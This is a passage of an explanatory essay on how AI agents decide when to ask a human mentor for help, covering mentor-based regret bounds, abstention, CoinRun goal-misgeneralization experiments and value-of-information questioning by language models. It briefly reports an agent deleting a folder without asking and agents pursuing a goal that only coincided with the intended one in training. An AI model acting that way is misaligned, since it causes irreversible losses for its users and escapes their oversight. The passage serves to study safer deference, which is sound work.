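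Permanent mistakes may not be the main reason the agent has to ask its mentor so many questions. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko's 2012 regret bound has the same exponent, even though it is for agents that can recover from every error. Both agents have to learn about a continuous space one region at a time. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent a set of recorded examples before it starts, so that the mentor wouldn't have to cover the whole space by answering questions. That looks like the most promising way to reduce the number of questions, because most deployed agents are trained extensively before they meet their first user.

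### A trigger that ignores the stakes

The agent asks for help when a state is far from the mentor's examples, regardless of how serious a mistake there would be. It observes neither risks nor rewards, so it cannot distinguish serious mistakes from minor ones. If two proposals are equally far from those examples, the agent asks about both or neither, even if one might misplace a comma and the other might wipe a server.

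This approach has one advantage over the value-of-information rule because it doesn't require the agent to estimate the probability of a loss. The agent therefore can't underestimate that probability, as the one that deleted the folder without asking did. The guarantee covers every pattern of risk that satisfies local generalization, including one in which the only danger is somewhere the agent hasn't asked about yet.

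To cover the worst case, the agent must treat the whole space as if it were as dangerous as its most dangerous part. Stakes enter the analysis only through L, which limits how fast the risk can rise with distance, and one value of L has to hold everywhere. Suppose a designer knew that risk rises only half as fast in some region. The agent could double its radius there without adding to the risk of any single mistake. In ten dimensions, this would divide the number of questions needed to cover the region by about 2¹⁰, or roughly 1,000. Even crude knowledge of the stakes would therefore save many questions, but the algorithm has no way to use it.

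Other researchers have tied requests for help to irreversibility instead of distance. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) consider robots that practise with little supervision and sometimes get into states they can't recover from alone, such as after pushing an object off a table. Their algorithm learns to detect and avoid such states, and aims to request help only when the robot needs it. This approach suits settings where a person can put the object back, but is less suitable when the fall would cause permanent damage, such as breaking a vase.

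### Who supplies the distance

To run the algorithm, we need only a reliable way to measure how far a state is from the nearest relevant example. We can do this without knowing L, or even which n numbers describe a state. Plaut and colleagues admit that such a measure amounts to a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which nobody has built.

The distance also has to reflect danger. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, X-ray spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm probably carry a similar risk of cancer, so an answer about one should apply to the other. But if the risk jumped above 3 mm, local generalization would fail, because the two spots would be close in size but carry very different risks. They reply that a better description of the spots would place them far apart.

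That is true, but the designer must then already know where the risk jumps. For an office agent, it may jump everywhere. The commands to delete "reports_old" and "reports_only" differ by a few letters, yet one folder may be a spare copy and the other the only copy. If distance is based on the text, the second command will count as familiar once the mentor has approved the first. Experiments are needed to find out whether existing detectors can measure a more relevant distance.

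Without this assumption, any departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, however similar the situation, so the agent would have to learn without making a single mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible for an agent that asks at a falling rate, even if the mentor's pattern is simple and the situations are well spread out.

### Mentors who are wrong, tired or slow

The guarantee is only relative to the mentor, so the agent may be as unsafe as its mentor. If the mentor has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe during the task, the agent's chance will approach a value no higher than 10%. If the mentor is almost certain to cause one eventually, matching the mentor does not make the agent safe. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to give up an application if no such mentor exists.

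Occasional slips are a bigger problem for the theory than consistent faults, because the model assumes that the mentor follows one fixed policy. Suppose a mentor who normally reaches around vases once reaches straight through one by mistake. The agent stores the example, and if its learner later proposes the same movement in a similar state, the distance check will let it through. The local generalization assumption excludes this case, since it requires an action the mentor took in one state to be nearly as safe in nearby states as the mentor's own choice there. Real people do slip, and more often when they are tired. At 30 seconds per answer, 31,600 questions would take one person about 260 hours, and 534,000 would take more than two years of full-time work.

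Plaut and colleagues keep regret and the number of questions as separate objectives because it is unclear how to weight one against the other. They show that both can grow more slowly than time, but this doesn't establish whether the benefit of any particular answer justified the effort of getting it.

Some other designs can do better than their mentor. Plaut and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Kosoy, whose agent eventually achieves the best possible average reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. But the result assumes finitely many states and hypotheses about the world, and the agent's regret grows in proportion to the number of states.

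The model also assumes that the mentor answers immediately, so the agent asks and acts within the same step. If the mentor is asleep or busy, the agent has no rule for what to do while it waits.

### Abstaining when nobody can answer

Sarah Liaw and Plaut study an agent that has no mentor but can abstain. At each step it sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it already has. Committing can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well at one familiar input, and the reward for committing changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs. The agent learns about the policy only by committing.

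An agent in this position can't safely start by trying everything once, as is usual. Suppose an input is at distance 2 from the familiar point with probability 1/2, at distance 4 with probability 1/4, at distance 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility contributes 1 to the average distance, so the average is infinite. If the reward falls at a steady rate with distance, the expected loss from committing blindly on the first input is also infinite.

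Caution cannot help if every input is remote. Suppose that over T steps every input lies at distance T, that committing either always earns 1 or always earns 1 − LT, and that abstaining earns 0. If L is 1 and T is a million, a single attempt might lose 999,999, while never trying might forgo a million. This is Heaven or Hell again, with abstention as a third option.

Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm that draws a trusted region around the familiar point and always abstains outside it. The region's radius is the natural logarithm of the number of steps, about 13.8 for a million steps. The algorithm divides the region into small cells and commits in each one until its results show, with high confidence, that committing there does harm on average, after which it abstains in that cell. It commits readily within the region because a mistake there causes only a limited loss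 and gives it information.

The regret again grows more slowly than time. One part of the bound grows as time to the power (n+1)/(n+2), where n is the number of dimensions. For a million steps, this part is 10,000 in one dimension and about 316,000 in ten, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. The logarithmic factor is about 190 even in one dimension, so the bound is of little use for runs of this length. In ten dimensions the trusted region contains more than 10¹⁶ cells, and the agent would never visit most of them.

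The rest of the bound comes from inputs outside the region. If the chance of meeting an input at distance r or more were 1/r, about 7% of inputs would lie beyond 13.8. The agent would abstain on all of them, no matter how good the policy is there.

These results depend on stronger assumptions than the mentor's theorem. The inputs come independently from one fixed distribution, so the agent's actions don't affect what it meets next. The algorithm needs to know L, which the mentor's algorithm does not. Doing nothing must always be safe, which excludes the drone above a busy road. And no loss in the model is truly permanent, because a long enough task can make up for any given loss, which is also why the trusted region grows with the length of the task. An owner who could not bear to lose the only copy of something would have no reason to accept a larger loss just because the task was longer.

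An agent that abstains also learns nothing about the input, so it will abstain every time it sees a similar one. If it asks a mentor instead, the answer makes the unfamiliar state familiar.

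## The CoinRun experiments on detecting novelty that matters

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a single small difference changes what the agent should do. Researchers have used it to test whether real detectors can give a mentor-based agent the measure of unfamiliarity it needs.

### A coin that never moved

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a two-dimensional level and has to jump over gaps and walls and avoid monsters to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so they vary widely. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin always lies at the right end of the level, next to a wall. An agent that has learned to seek the coin therefore behaves the same as one that has learned to head for the wall, and both earn the same reward.

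In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers moved the coin to a random place after training. The agent still jumped the gaps and dodged the monsters, but it ran past the coin to the wall. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls the underlying problem goal-environment ambiguity, which the coffee robot also faced.

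More varied training can remove the ambiguity. In the 2021 experiments, agents were less likely to ignore the coin if more of their training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. As with the vase, though, the designers have to think of the change in advance.

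Two other methods require less from designers. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a maze in which cheese usually lies in the top-left corner. Its training methods increase the share of rare levels where the cheese lies elsewhere, which prevented goal misgeneralization in some cases. Designers must still supply a few such levels. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to pursue the coin by continuing to train in the test levels without reward information, but it needed access to those levels before it had to perform in them.

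An agent without such preparation has to detect the ambiguity during deployment and ask.

### Eight ways to decide when to ask

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether an agent could do this. They trained one agent on levels with the coin at the wall, using PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. They trained a second agent, the mentor, on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever it asked for help, the mentor chose its action for that step only, and the first agent did not learn from the mentor's choices.

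Trinh and colleagues adjusted each trigger to fire more or less often and compared the average rewards at each rate of asking. They did not limit the agent to a fixed number of questions or subtract a penalty for asking from its reward, because the appropriate penalty varies so much between applications. A trigger that yields a higher average reward than another at the same rate of asking is better, whatever the penalty.

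Five of the triggers used the agent's uncertainty about its next action. At every step, the agent's network gives each possible action a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The agent then draws an action at random according to those probabilities. It asked for help if

- the highest probability was low
- the highest logit was low
- the probability of the action it had drawn was low
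- the logit of the action it had drawn was low
- the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, was high.

Two more triggers used Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that maps training observations to points and learns the tightest sphere it can fit around them. A new observation counts as more anomalous the further it falls from the centre. One version used the image on the screen, and the other used the agent's internal features, taken from the second-to-last layer of its network. The eighth trigger produced a request for help with a fixed probability at every step, regardless of the situation.

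| Trigger | Result |
|---|---|
| Five measures of uncertainty about the action | Better than no help, with no significant difference between them |
| Deep SVDD on the image | Barely better than the five |
| Deep SVDD on internal features | Clearly better than the five |
| Asking at random | Much better than the five, about equal to Deep SVDD on internal features |

Asking for help therefore improved the agent's results, even when it asked very rarely, but no detector clearly beat asking at random.

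The agent's uncertainty was a poor guide to when to ask for help because it rose too late. With the first five triggers, the agent seldom asked as it approached the misplaced coin. It asked most often at the right-hand wall, where it had expected the level to end, after it had already passed the coin. Random questions were spread over the whole level, so the mentor could sometimes steer the agent to the coin on the way.

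Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds from training data, so that a threshold at the 20th percentile would flag 20% of training steps. It also flagged almost exactly 20% of steps in the test levels, and the same was true at other percentiles. So the agent was about as confident overall with the coin in the wrong place as it had been with the coin at the wall.

### The missing coin

To find out how much better a trigger could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two more triggers directly on the test levels, which designers could not normally do. Each learned from reward when to use the agent's action and when to use the mentor's. Both did far better than every other trigger, and the combination of agent and mentor even beat the mentor playing alone, so asking all the time was not the best policy.

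The trigger that used the image learned to call the mentor in response to the coin. It did so on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The trigger that used the agent's internal features called the mentor on 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It made these calls near ledges, where the mentor could show the agent whether to jump and how far. Many of the coins in its training levels lay on ledges, so this rule worked well without reference to the coin itself.

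Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state probably doesn't represent the coin at all. In training, the coin provided no information about reward that the wall didn't also provide, so the network didn't need to track both. The evidence is indirect, because it comes from what a trigger learned to do with one layer of the network. Earlier layers may represent the coin and later ones discard it, but that wouldn't help a trigger that uses only the later layers.

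### The 2026 follow-up

Plaut summarises a follow-up he co-wrote with Pavel Czempin, Tu Trinh and others, which was under submission in early 2026. In the new experiments, a request for help gives the mentor control for the rest of the level. Plaut prefers this for high-stakes applications, where he thinks the mentor should take over whenever there is substantial uncertainty. The baseline now chooses at random, at the start of each level, whether to hand that level to the mentor.

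Two simple triggers did best. With one, the agent asks for help when its highest action probability is low. With the other, which the researchers call Heuristic, it asks with a fixed probability at every step. Neither Deep SVDD nor an ensemble, which compares the outputs of several networks, beat the random baseline. Plaut describes all the methods as moderately successful at best. The average rewards he plots lie between roughly 8 and 10 out of 10, so even the unaided agent often collected the coin, probably because the coin lay in its path.

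Heuristic is the same rule as the random trigger of 2024, except that the mentor now stays in control once asked. The rule doesn't track time, but the agent is more likely to ask on levels that take longer. Suppose it asks with a probability of 0.2% at each step (an invented figure). If it finishes a level in 100 steps, the chance that it has asked is 18%. If it reaches the wall without the coin and stays there until the game's limit of 1,000 steps, the chance is 86%. The mentor therefore takes over most of the levels that have gone wrong and few of those that are going well.

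The change in how the mentor helps may also explain why the highest-probability trigger did so much better than in 2024. If the trigger still fires mainly at the wall, a mentor who keeps control can go back for the coin, but if the mentor controls only one step at a time, the agent may run back to the wall.

Plaut points out that Heuristic succeeds only because reaching the wall does no harm. If the wall killed the agent at step 100, the agent would have asked for help on only 18% of those levels, and sometimes after it had passed the coin. He suggests testing a version of the game in which the wrong goal is fatal. Until then, the results support a rule like "ask if this is taking too long" for mistakes the mentor can still repair, but not for permanent ones.

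The evidence also comes from small networks playing simple games. *YRC-Bench* (2025) tests more broadly when a novice agent should hand control to an expert. It includes grid worlds, several video games and simulated robot tasks, and lets researchers vary how competent the expert is. As in CoinRun, the novice has mastered its training tasks and has never needed the expert.

### Relevant and irrelevant novelty

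Novelty is relevant if it changes which action is right. Moving the coin is relevant because the agent should now stop for it or turn back. A new combination of background, ground colour and monsters is usually irrelevant because the agent can play as before.

A detector can flag an irrelevant feature that looks unusual or miss a change in the relevant one, and the image-based version of Deep SVDD probably did both. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the coin takes up too few pixels to stand out from the background. If a detector adds up differences across an image, a change to a 20-pixel coin counts a hundredth as much as a similar change to a 2,000-pixel background.

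Making such a detector more sensitive reduces misses but adds false alarms, because the scenery still affects its output more than the coin does. Using the agent's internal features instead removes some of the irrelevant detail, but in CoinRun it also removed information about the coin. The version of Deep SVDD that used those features triggered requests for help throughout the level, and Trinh and colleagues found no connection between these requests and the appearance of the coin.

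Plaut suspects that the standard detectors failed because researchers developed them for a different problem, such as recognising an unfamiliar kind of object in a photograph. In CoinRun, every object is familiar and only one has changed position. The office agent faces many changes of this kind. An instruction to "send the report to the client" looks the same whether the client's address belongs to the right company or to a competitor with a similar name.

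### Why higher stakes do not help

An agent can't make up for a poor detector by weighing stakes, because it can estimate how harmful a mistake would be only from the features it has.

Let f(x) be the agent's internal description of a situation x, and suppose that it decides whether to ask by some calculation g based on that description. If two situations have the same description, so that f(x) = f(x′), then g(f(x)) = g(f(x′)). The agent will ask in both or in neither, whether g measures uncertainty, novelty or the value of information. (If g includes a random draw, the agent will ask in both with the same probability.)

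CoinRun shows how this affects the value-of-information rule. By the end of training, the agent collected the coin, worth 10 points, on about 95% of levels. An agent that relied on this record would estimate the value of running right at 9.5 points. A perfect answer from the mentor could then add at most 0.5 points, so the agent would not ask if there were a 1-point penalty for asking. On a level where the agent had already passed the coin, running right would earn nothing and the answer would be worth 10 points. But if the agent's description of the level left out the coin, the agent would still estimate the answer's value at 0.5 points.

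Now suppose the coin is worth 1,000 points. The estimated value of an answer rises to 50, so the agent asks on every level, including those where the coin is at the wall. Higher stakes make the agent ask more often without making it better at choosing when to ask, so the human is back to supervising it constantly.

Agents that avoid estimating stakes have the same weakness. For example, a mentor-based agent with a distance check treats states that differ only in the coin's position as identical if its distance measure ignores the coin. If the mentor had moved right in a level where the coin was ahead, the agent would copy that move in a level where the coin was behind. Such a measure violates the assumption behind the safety guarantee, but the agent could not discover this before acting.

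The coffee robot may recognise the vase and be unsure only about its value, so it can ask, "May I break this?" The CoinRun agent is in a worse position because it would first have to notice that there was something to ask about.

### Appraising an unfamiliar event

Wray, Jones and Laird (2025), in *Requirements for Recognition and Rapid Response to Unfamiliar Events*, propose that agents use general knowledge to assess how an unfamiliar event bears on their goals. They consider situations outside an agent's design scope, meaning the conditions its designers assumed it would face, and classify these situations by what the agent lacks.

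In an out-of-distribution situation, the agent has the right features but has never encountered this combination of values. One example is a self-driving car that has to go much faster than 100 miles an hour after training on ordinary North American roads. In other situations, the sensors pick up the important information, but the agent has no feature for it. This could happen to a lane-following system that has never encountered snow. In the worst case, the sensors can't pick up the information. A car near a volcano might be unable to distinguish lava from rock, so it would treat both the same way when planning its route.

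The CoinRun agent is like the car in the snow, because the coin is on the screen but the agent apparently doesn't use it to choose its actions. A better threshold might help the car that is going too fast, but the car in the snow needs another source of knowledge, and the car near the volcano needs another sensor.

Wray and colleagues list eight requirements for a good response. These include usually surviving a first encounter with a danger, coping with irreversible changes, reacting as quickly as the situation demands, continuing the mission where possible and improving after only a few similar events. They argue that no existing approach meets all eight. A drone that returns to base whenever something is strange abandons its mission. A robot that always stops to plan may run out of time. Some systems classify the type of novelty and choose a response to match, but they don't consider how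 much time they have to respond.

Wray and colleagues take their alternative from appraisal theory, which psychologists developed to explain emotions. According to this theory, people quickly judge an event by its novelty, pleasantness, urgency and fit with their goals and norms, and by how much control they have over it. An unexpected event that someone can't control may bring relief if it helps their goals and fear if it doesn't. Wray and colleagues are interested in these judgements because they apply in any domain and help people choose how to make a decision. A new, urgent and unpleasant event may call for immediate escape, while a new and pleasant one with no deadline leaves time to think.

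They present this as a way for an agent to cope on its own, but a designer could also use it to trigger deference. The office agent could ignore a web page's new layout, because the layout doesn't affect its task. It could ask about an unexpected request to share customer records, because the request conflicts with a norm and can wait. If a disk began to fail and nobody could answer in time, it could copy the data first and ask afterwards.

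Appraisal can fail when an agent has learned the wrong goal. In CoinRun, an agent whose learned goal is to reach the wall would judge the coin irrelevant and the wall desirable. To question that judgement, it would need knowledge from outside its training, such as the fact that video game players usually collect coins. Such general knowledge might well help, but Wray and colleagues have not tested the idea. They offer an analysis and a hypothesis, and state that they do not present an implementation.

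### When an agent's instructions conflict

Jones, Wray and Laird (2026), in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, consider a narrower kind of unfamiliar event, in which an agent can't satisfy all its orders, rules, norms and goals at once. Designers can often find outright contradictions between these constraints in advance. Jones and colleagues concentrate on conflicts that depend on the situation, either because no available action satisfies every constraint or because the agent doesn't know enough to tell which action would.

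They outline a process with five steps:

1. Recognise that the conflict is new, before acting on the existing policy.
2. Work out what type of conflict it is.
3. Look for further information that might be relevant.
4. Propose several courses of action, evaluate them and choose one.
5. Carry out the choice and monitor whether it resolves the conflict.

One scenario from Jones and colleagues shows why the third step matters. An autonomous ship with urgent orders to return to port is 20 nautical miles away when it learns that a sailor fell overboard somewhere between 5 and 15 miles back. It has enough fuel to go back about 10 miles safely. They simulated 1,000 such cases and had the ship weigh the importance of a rescue against that of reaching port, with various safety margins.

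The best settings seemed to strike a reasonable balance, but they sometimes made the ship turn for home after it had spotted the sailor. Most people believe that rescuers who have found someone have a duty to save them. The calculation did not include this duty, and changing the weights could not add it. A policy that let the ship abandon a search, but never a sailor it had spotted, did nearly as well on both rescues and returns to port. In this case, making the decision depend on whether the ship had spotted the sailor was more useful than adjusting the stakes again.

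In another scenario, pirates attack four merchant ships at once and the autonomous ship can defend only one. Over 1,000 simulated attacks, it avoided more ransom on average by defending the ship for which the expected savings were greatest than by going to the nearest ship or the one with the highest ransom. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has a 20% chance of saving a tanker from a ransom of $8 million and a 70% chance of saving a container ship from one of $3 million. The expected savings are $1.6 million and $2.1 million, so it should defend the container ship.

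Jones and colleagues then add a memo with the news that smaller merchant ships now carry water cannons. If the container ship could repel 60% of attacks by itself, the expected saving from defending it would fall to $0.84 million, and the autonomous ship should go to the tanker. A memo about new paint would be just as novel but would not change where the ship should go. The agent can tell which memo matters only if it knows how water cannons affect an attack.

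Jones and colleagues implemented the scenarios and decision strategies in Python. They outlined the five-step process, drawing on earlier prototypes, but left its implementation for future work. They assumed the agent already has the relevant knowledge, and they relied on their own analysis of what people would expect rather than a survey. The simulations therefore show how much the right information can improve a decision, but don't test whether an agent could recognise that information for itself.

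None of the five steps involves asking a person. A ship with a radio could add calling its commanders to its options in step 4, and they could easily answer a question about a sailor in plain sight. But the ship would have to recognise the sighting as a reason to call.

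## Language-model agents that weigh the value of a question

Language models have general knowledge that the CoinRun agent lacked. A model can often identify what information is missing from a request, such as the date of a flight or the owner of a folder, and ask for it. It still needs a rule for deciding which questions are worth asking. Many earlier rules relied on confidence. For example, KnowNo, a robot planner that Allen Ren and colleagues published in 2023, uses a language model to score the possible meanings of an instruction and keeps those that score above a cutoff. A statistical method called conformal prediction sets the cutoff from solved examples, so that the right meaning is kept in, say, 90% of similar cases. If more than one meaning is left, the robot asks for help. Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, point out that scoring every option can take too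 much computation when there are many. KnowNo's rule also ignores both the stakes and the burden on the person. If the robot can't tell which of two mugs to fetch, it asks, just as it would with two medicines. If only one meaning is left, it acts without asking, however harmful a mistake would be.

### Putting a price on each question

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, replace the confidence cutoff with the value-of-information calculation from the folder example. The method needs no extra training. At each turn, a program prompts the language model for estimates and does the arithmetic:

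1. The model gives a probability to each possibility on a list, such as the diseases a patient might have.
2. The program calculates the expected utility of each available action and finds the best one.
3. The model proposes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, and predicts how likely each answer is.
4. For each possible answer, the program adds the imagined exchange to the conversation and asks the model for new probabilities. It then finds the best action in that case.
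5. The program averages the values of these best actions and subtracts the value of the best action now. The result is the value of the question, from which it subtracts the question's cost.
6. If any question is still worth more than zero, the agent asks the best one and repeats the process with the real answer. Otherwise it commits to an action.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives appendicitis a probability of 60% and a bowel infection 40%, and that a correct diagnosis is worth 10. Diagnosing appendicitis now is worth 6 on average. The agent could first ask about a symptom that 90% of patients with appendicitis have, but only 30% of those with an infection. If it diagnosed appendicitis after a yes and an infection after a no, it would be right 54% + 28% = 82% of the time, which is worth 8.2. The difference, 2.2, is the value of asking.

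In a guessing game where a right answer was worth only 1, the same question would be worth 0.22. If each question reduced the agent's payoff by 0.5, the agent should ask about the diagnosis but not in the game. An agent using a confidence cutoff would make the same choice in both cases, because it is equally unsure in both.

### Results at different prices

Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two models from 2025, on four tasks:

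- **Animals.** The agent identifies one of 100 animals by asking yes-or-no questions. A correct guess is worth 1.
- **Diagnosis.** The agent identifies one of 15 diseases, starting from the record of a real conversation between a doctor and a patient. A correct diagnosis is worth 10.
- **Flights.** The agent sees which flights a user chose in five earlier rounds, then picks one of three new flights. The score depends on the user's hidden preferences about features such as price and number of stops.
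- **Shopping.** The agent buys a product after the researchers have removed details such as size or colour from the request. GPT-4o scores the purchase from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the intended product.

The alternatives were never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when to ask, and asking until the model's confidence reached a cutoff. The researchers tried several fixed numbers and cutoffs and compared their method with whichever did best at each penalty per question. This gave the alternatives an advantage, since a designer would not normally know the best setting in advance.

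Dong and colleagues count 18 of 20 conditions in which their method matched or beat the best alternative. In some of the conditions counted as matches, it scored slightly lower. With GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01 per question, for example, it scored 14.14 on animals and diagnosis combined, while an agent that always used its full allowance of questions scored 14.40. The table gives the combined scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash as the cost of a question rises.

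| Cost of a question | Value-of-information method | Best alternative | What the best alternative did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | Asked until 90% confident |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | Asked until 90% confident |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Asked five questions |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | Asked until 50% confident |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | Never asked |

The method had its largest lead at a cost of 0.05, although the paper's appendix gives a much narrower lead there, 4.05 against 3.79. It lost at 0.10 and 0.20. An agent with accurate estimates can always choose not to ask, so on average it should do at least as well as one that never asks. The loss at 0.20 therefore means that the model overestimated how much its questions would help, unless it was just unlucky.

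The appendix also reports the two tasks separately. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, Gemini asked 4.2 questions per animal game and guessed right 15% of the time. It earned 0.15 per game but lost 0.21 to penalties, so it would have done better to guess immediately. In diagnosis, it asked about seven questions and was right 50% of the time, compared with 6% without asking, so it earned 5 and lost 0.35. The combined score appears to add up ten animal games and one diagnosis, in which case the method's whole advantage over never asking came from diagnosis. GPT-4.1 did better with animals, asking about 11 questions per game, guessing right 74% of the time and scoring 0.17 after penalties.

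One likely source of error is that the method looks only one question ahead. If all 100 animals are equally likely, a yes-or-no question can raise the chance of a correct guess from 1% to at most 2%, which is worth 0.01. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, an agent that calculated this exactly would stop and guess. But seven well-chosen questions would almost always identify the animal, for a total penalty of only 0.35.

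The agent kept asking anyway, perhaps because its estimates were inflated. In one game that Dong and colleagues show, the model was 5% confident after the first answer but valued the next question at 0.26. A question with two possible answers can at most double the chance of a correct guess, so it should have been worth no more than 0.05. The two figures come from separate prompts and may reflect different beliefs. But if the model often exaggerates like this, the error would offset the method's short-sightedness when the penalty for asking is small and lead it to ask too much when the penalty is large.

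### Where the utilities come from

Dong and colleagues describe their method as parameter-free because it has no confidence cutoff to tune. Someone still has to supply the utilities and the cost of a question, and the agent's behaviour depends on their ratio. With a stake of 10 and a cost of 0.05, a question is worth asking if it raises the chance of a correct diagnosis by more than half a percentage point. With a stake of 1, the chance of a correct guess has to rise by more than 5 percentage points. Valuing a diagnosis at 100 would make the agent ask much more.

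This still improves on a cutoff. It is easier for a designer to judge that one mistake is ten times as bad as another than to work out how confident an agent should be before it stops asking. The same utilities also work for every question the agent considers, whereas the best cutoff changed with the penalty for asking.

The utilities in these experiments are simple, though. Every wrong diagnosis scores 0, whether the agent confuses two mild illnesses or misses an emergency, and no action can do lasting damage. An office agent would have to estimate the utility of each action itself, and it could underestimate a loss, as the agent that deleted the folder did. The experiments also apply the same penalty to every question, even though the user has probably lost patience by the twelfth. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this simplification and note that the rule would also work with a more realistic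 penalty.

The calculation also depends on the model's probabilities. Dong and colleagues checked the calibration of each model by comparing the probability it gave its leading answer with how often that answer was right. The probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diagnosis, which the researchers attribute to complex and noisy symptoms.

Such errors also matter most in diagnosis, because the calculation multiplies them by a stake of 10. If the model gives its leading diagnosis a 95% probability, it will estimate that perfect information is worth only 0.5. If such diagnoses are right only 70% of the time, perfect information is actually worth 3.

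High stakes can partly compensate for overconfidence by making the agent keep asking questions. In one of the paper's examples, a rule with a 90% cutoff would have stopped after nine questions with the wrong diagnosis. The value-of-information agent estimated that another question was worth 0.70, so it continued and reached the right diagnosis after thirteen. High stakes would not have helped if the model had assigned 100% probability to the wrong diagnosis, because the agent would then have estimated the value of any further question as zero.

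### Measuring the help an agent misses

Designers who find it hard to put a price on a person's time can instead decide how much useful help the agent may miss. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, take this approach. They use "support" for anything the agent can call on, including a person, a database or further tests. Support is beneficial if it would materially improve the agent's output, for instance by turning a wrong answer into a right one. The missed-support error is the share of these beneficial cases in which the agent acts alone:

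missed-support error = P(agent acts alone | support would have helped).

An agent that always asks has zero error. The aim is to ask as rarely as possible while keeping the error below a limit the designer chooses.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best rule is to request support when its value exceeds a threshold. They define that value as the probability that support would help in the case at hand. Every request counts the same towards the total, so the agent should make the requests most likely to help.

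In an invented example, an agent faces 100 cases. Asking a human has an 80% chance of helping in each of 20 cases, a 30% chance in each of another 30, and a 10% chance in each of the remaining 50. On average, asking would help in 16 + 9 + 5 = 30 cases. If the agent is allowed to miss one in six of these, it should ask about the first two groups and act alone in the third. It then makes 50 requests and misses 5 of the 30 on average. An agent that chose cases at random would need about 83 requests to miss as few.

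The threshold applies to the chance that support would help, which can differ from the agent's uncertainty. When the supervisor knows no more than the agent, as with the undocumented server setting, support has little value even when the agent is very unsure.

### Why the agent must sometimes ask at random

An agent that acts alone doesn't find out whether support would have helped. If it asked for support only in cases above its threshold, it could keep missing the same kind of case where support would help, without ever detecting it. Kiyani and colleagues therefore have it also ask in a random fraction of the cases below the threshold, for example 10%. These checks also show how many such cases the agent is missing.

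The agent scores each case by its estimated value of support, and compares the score with a threshold λ. When it has asked and support turned out to help, it updates the threshold:

λ ← λ − (η/p) × [(1 − p) × 1{score below λ} − α].

Here α is the target missed-support error, p is the probability with which the agent asked, and η sets the step size. The term 1{score below λ} is 1 if the score was below the threshold and 0 otherwise. If support didn't help, the threshold stays the same.

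With α at 20% and random checks at 10%, a check that finds a beneficial case below the threshold lowers the threshold by 10 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 7 steps, so the agent will ask more often. This large correction makes up for the nine similar cases that, on average, the agent didn't check. A beneficial case above the threshold raises it by 0.2 steps. The two adjustments balance when about 22% of beneficial cases fall below the threshold. The agent catches a tenth of those through random checks and misses the rest, so it misses 20% of all beneficial cases, which matches α.

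These checks are a safe way to explore, since the worst result is an unnecessary question. But the agent then has to know whether support improved its answer. In most experiments, the researchers could compare the answers with and without support to a known correct one. In ordinary work, the agent might have to assume that support helped whenever it changed the answer, which Kiyani and colleagues consider reasonable if the support is reliable.

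They prove that the missed-support error stays close to the target without any assumption about what kinds of cases arrive, but the guarantee only becomes useful after many cases. With random checks at 10% and 95% confidence, the largest term in the bound allows the error to exceed its target by 59 percentage points after 1,000 beneficial cases, and by 6 points after 100,000. In the experiments, the error settled near its target much sooner.

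### How well models decide for themselves

Kiyani and colleagues tested three models on four tasks: diagnosing patients, answering questions about tables, planning household chores and solving maths problems. Depending on the task, the support available was further medical findings, database queries, facts about the home, or hints from a stronger model. The researchers first let each model decide when to ask. The table gives some of the results. Its last column shows the share of cases where asking would have helped that a model would miss if it asked equally often but at random, which equals the share of all cases in which it didn't ask.

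| Model and task | Support would help | Model asked | Beneficial cases missed | Missed if asking at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, maths | 4.2% | 65.4% | 14.3% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, diagnosis | 20.3% | 54.0% | 27.6% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, diagnosis | 34.1% | 47.1% | 52.8% | 52.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, diagnosis | 10.6% | 23.4% | 70.8% | 76.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, maths | 16.8% | 28.4% | 71.4% | 71.6% |

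In maths, Gemini chose well which problems to ask about, although it asked for support on 65% of them when support would have helped with only 4%. Its choices in diagnosis were no better than chance, and neither were Qwen's in maths. As in CoinRun, a trigger for asking should have to do better than asking at random.

The researchers then ran their own method with the target for missed support set to the rate each model had reached on its own. The best versions used scores that learned from feedback which kinds of request tended to need support. With one family of these scores, the method asked less often than the model alone in all 12 combinations of model and task, and with another it did so in 11. The method therefore wastes fewer questions, but it can still miss useful help often. For Qwen in diagnosis, the target allowed it to miss 70.8% of beneficial cases.

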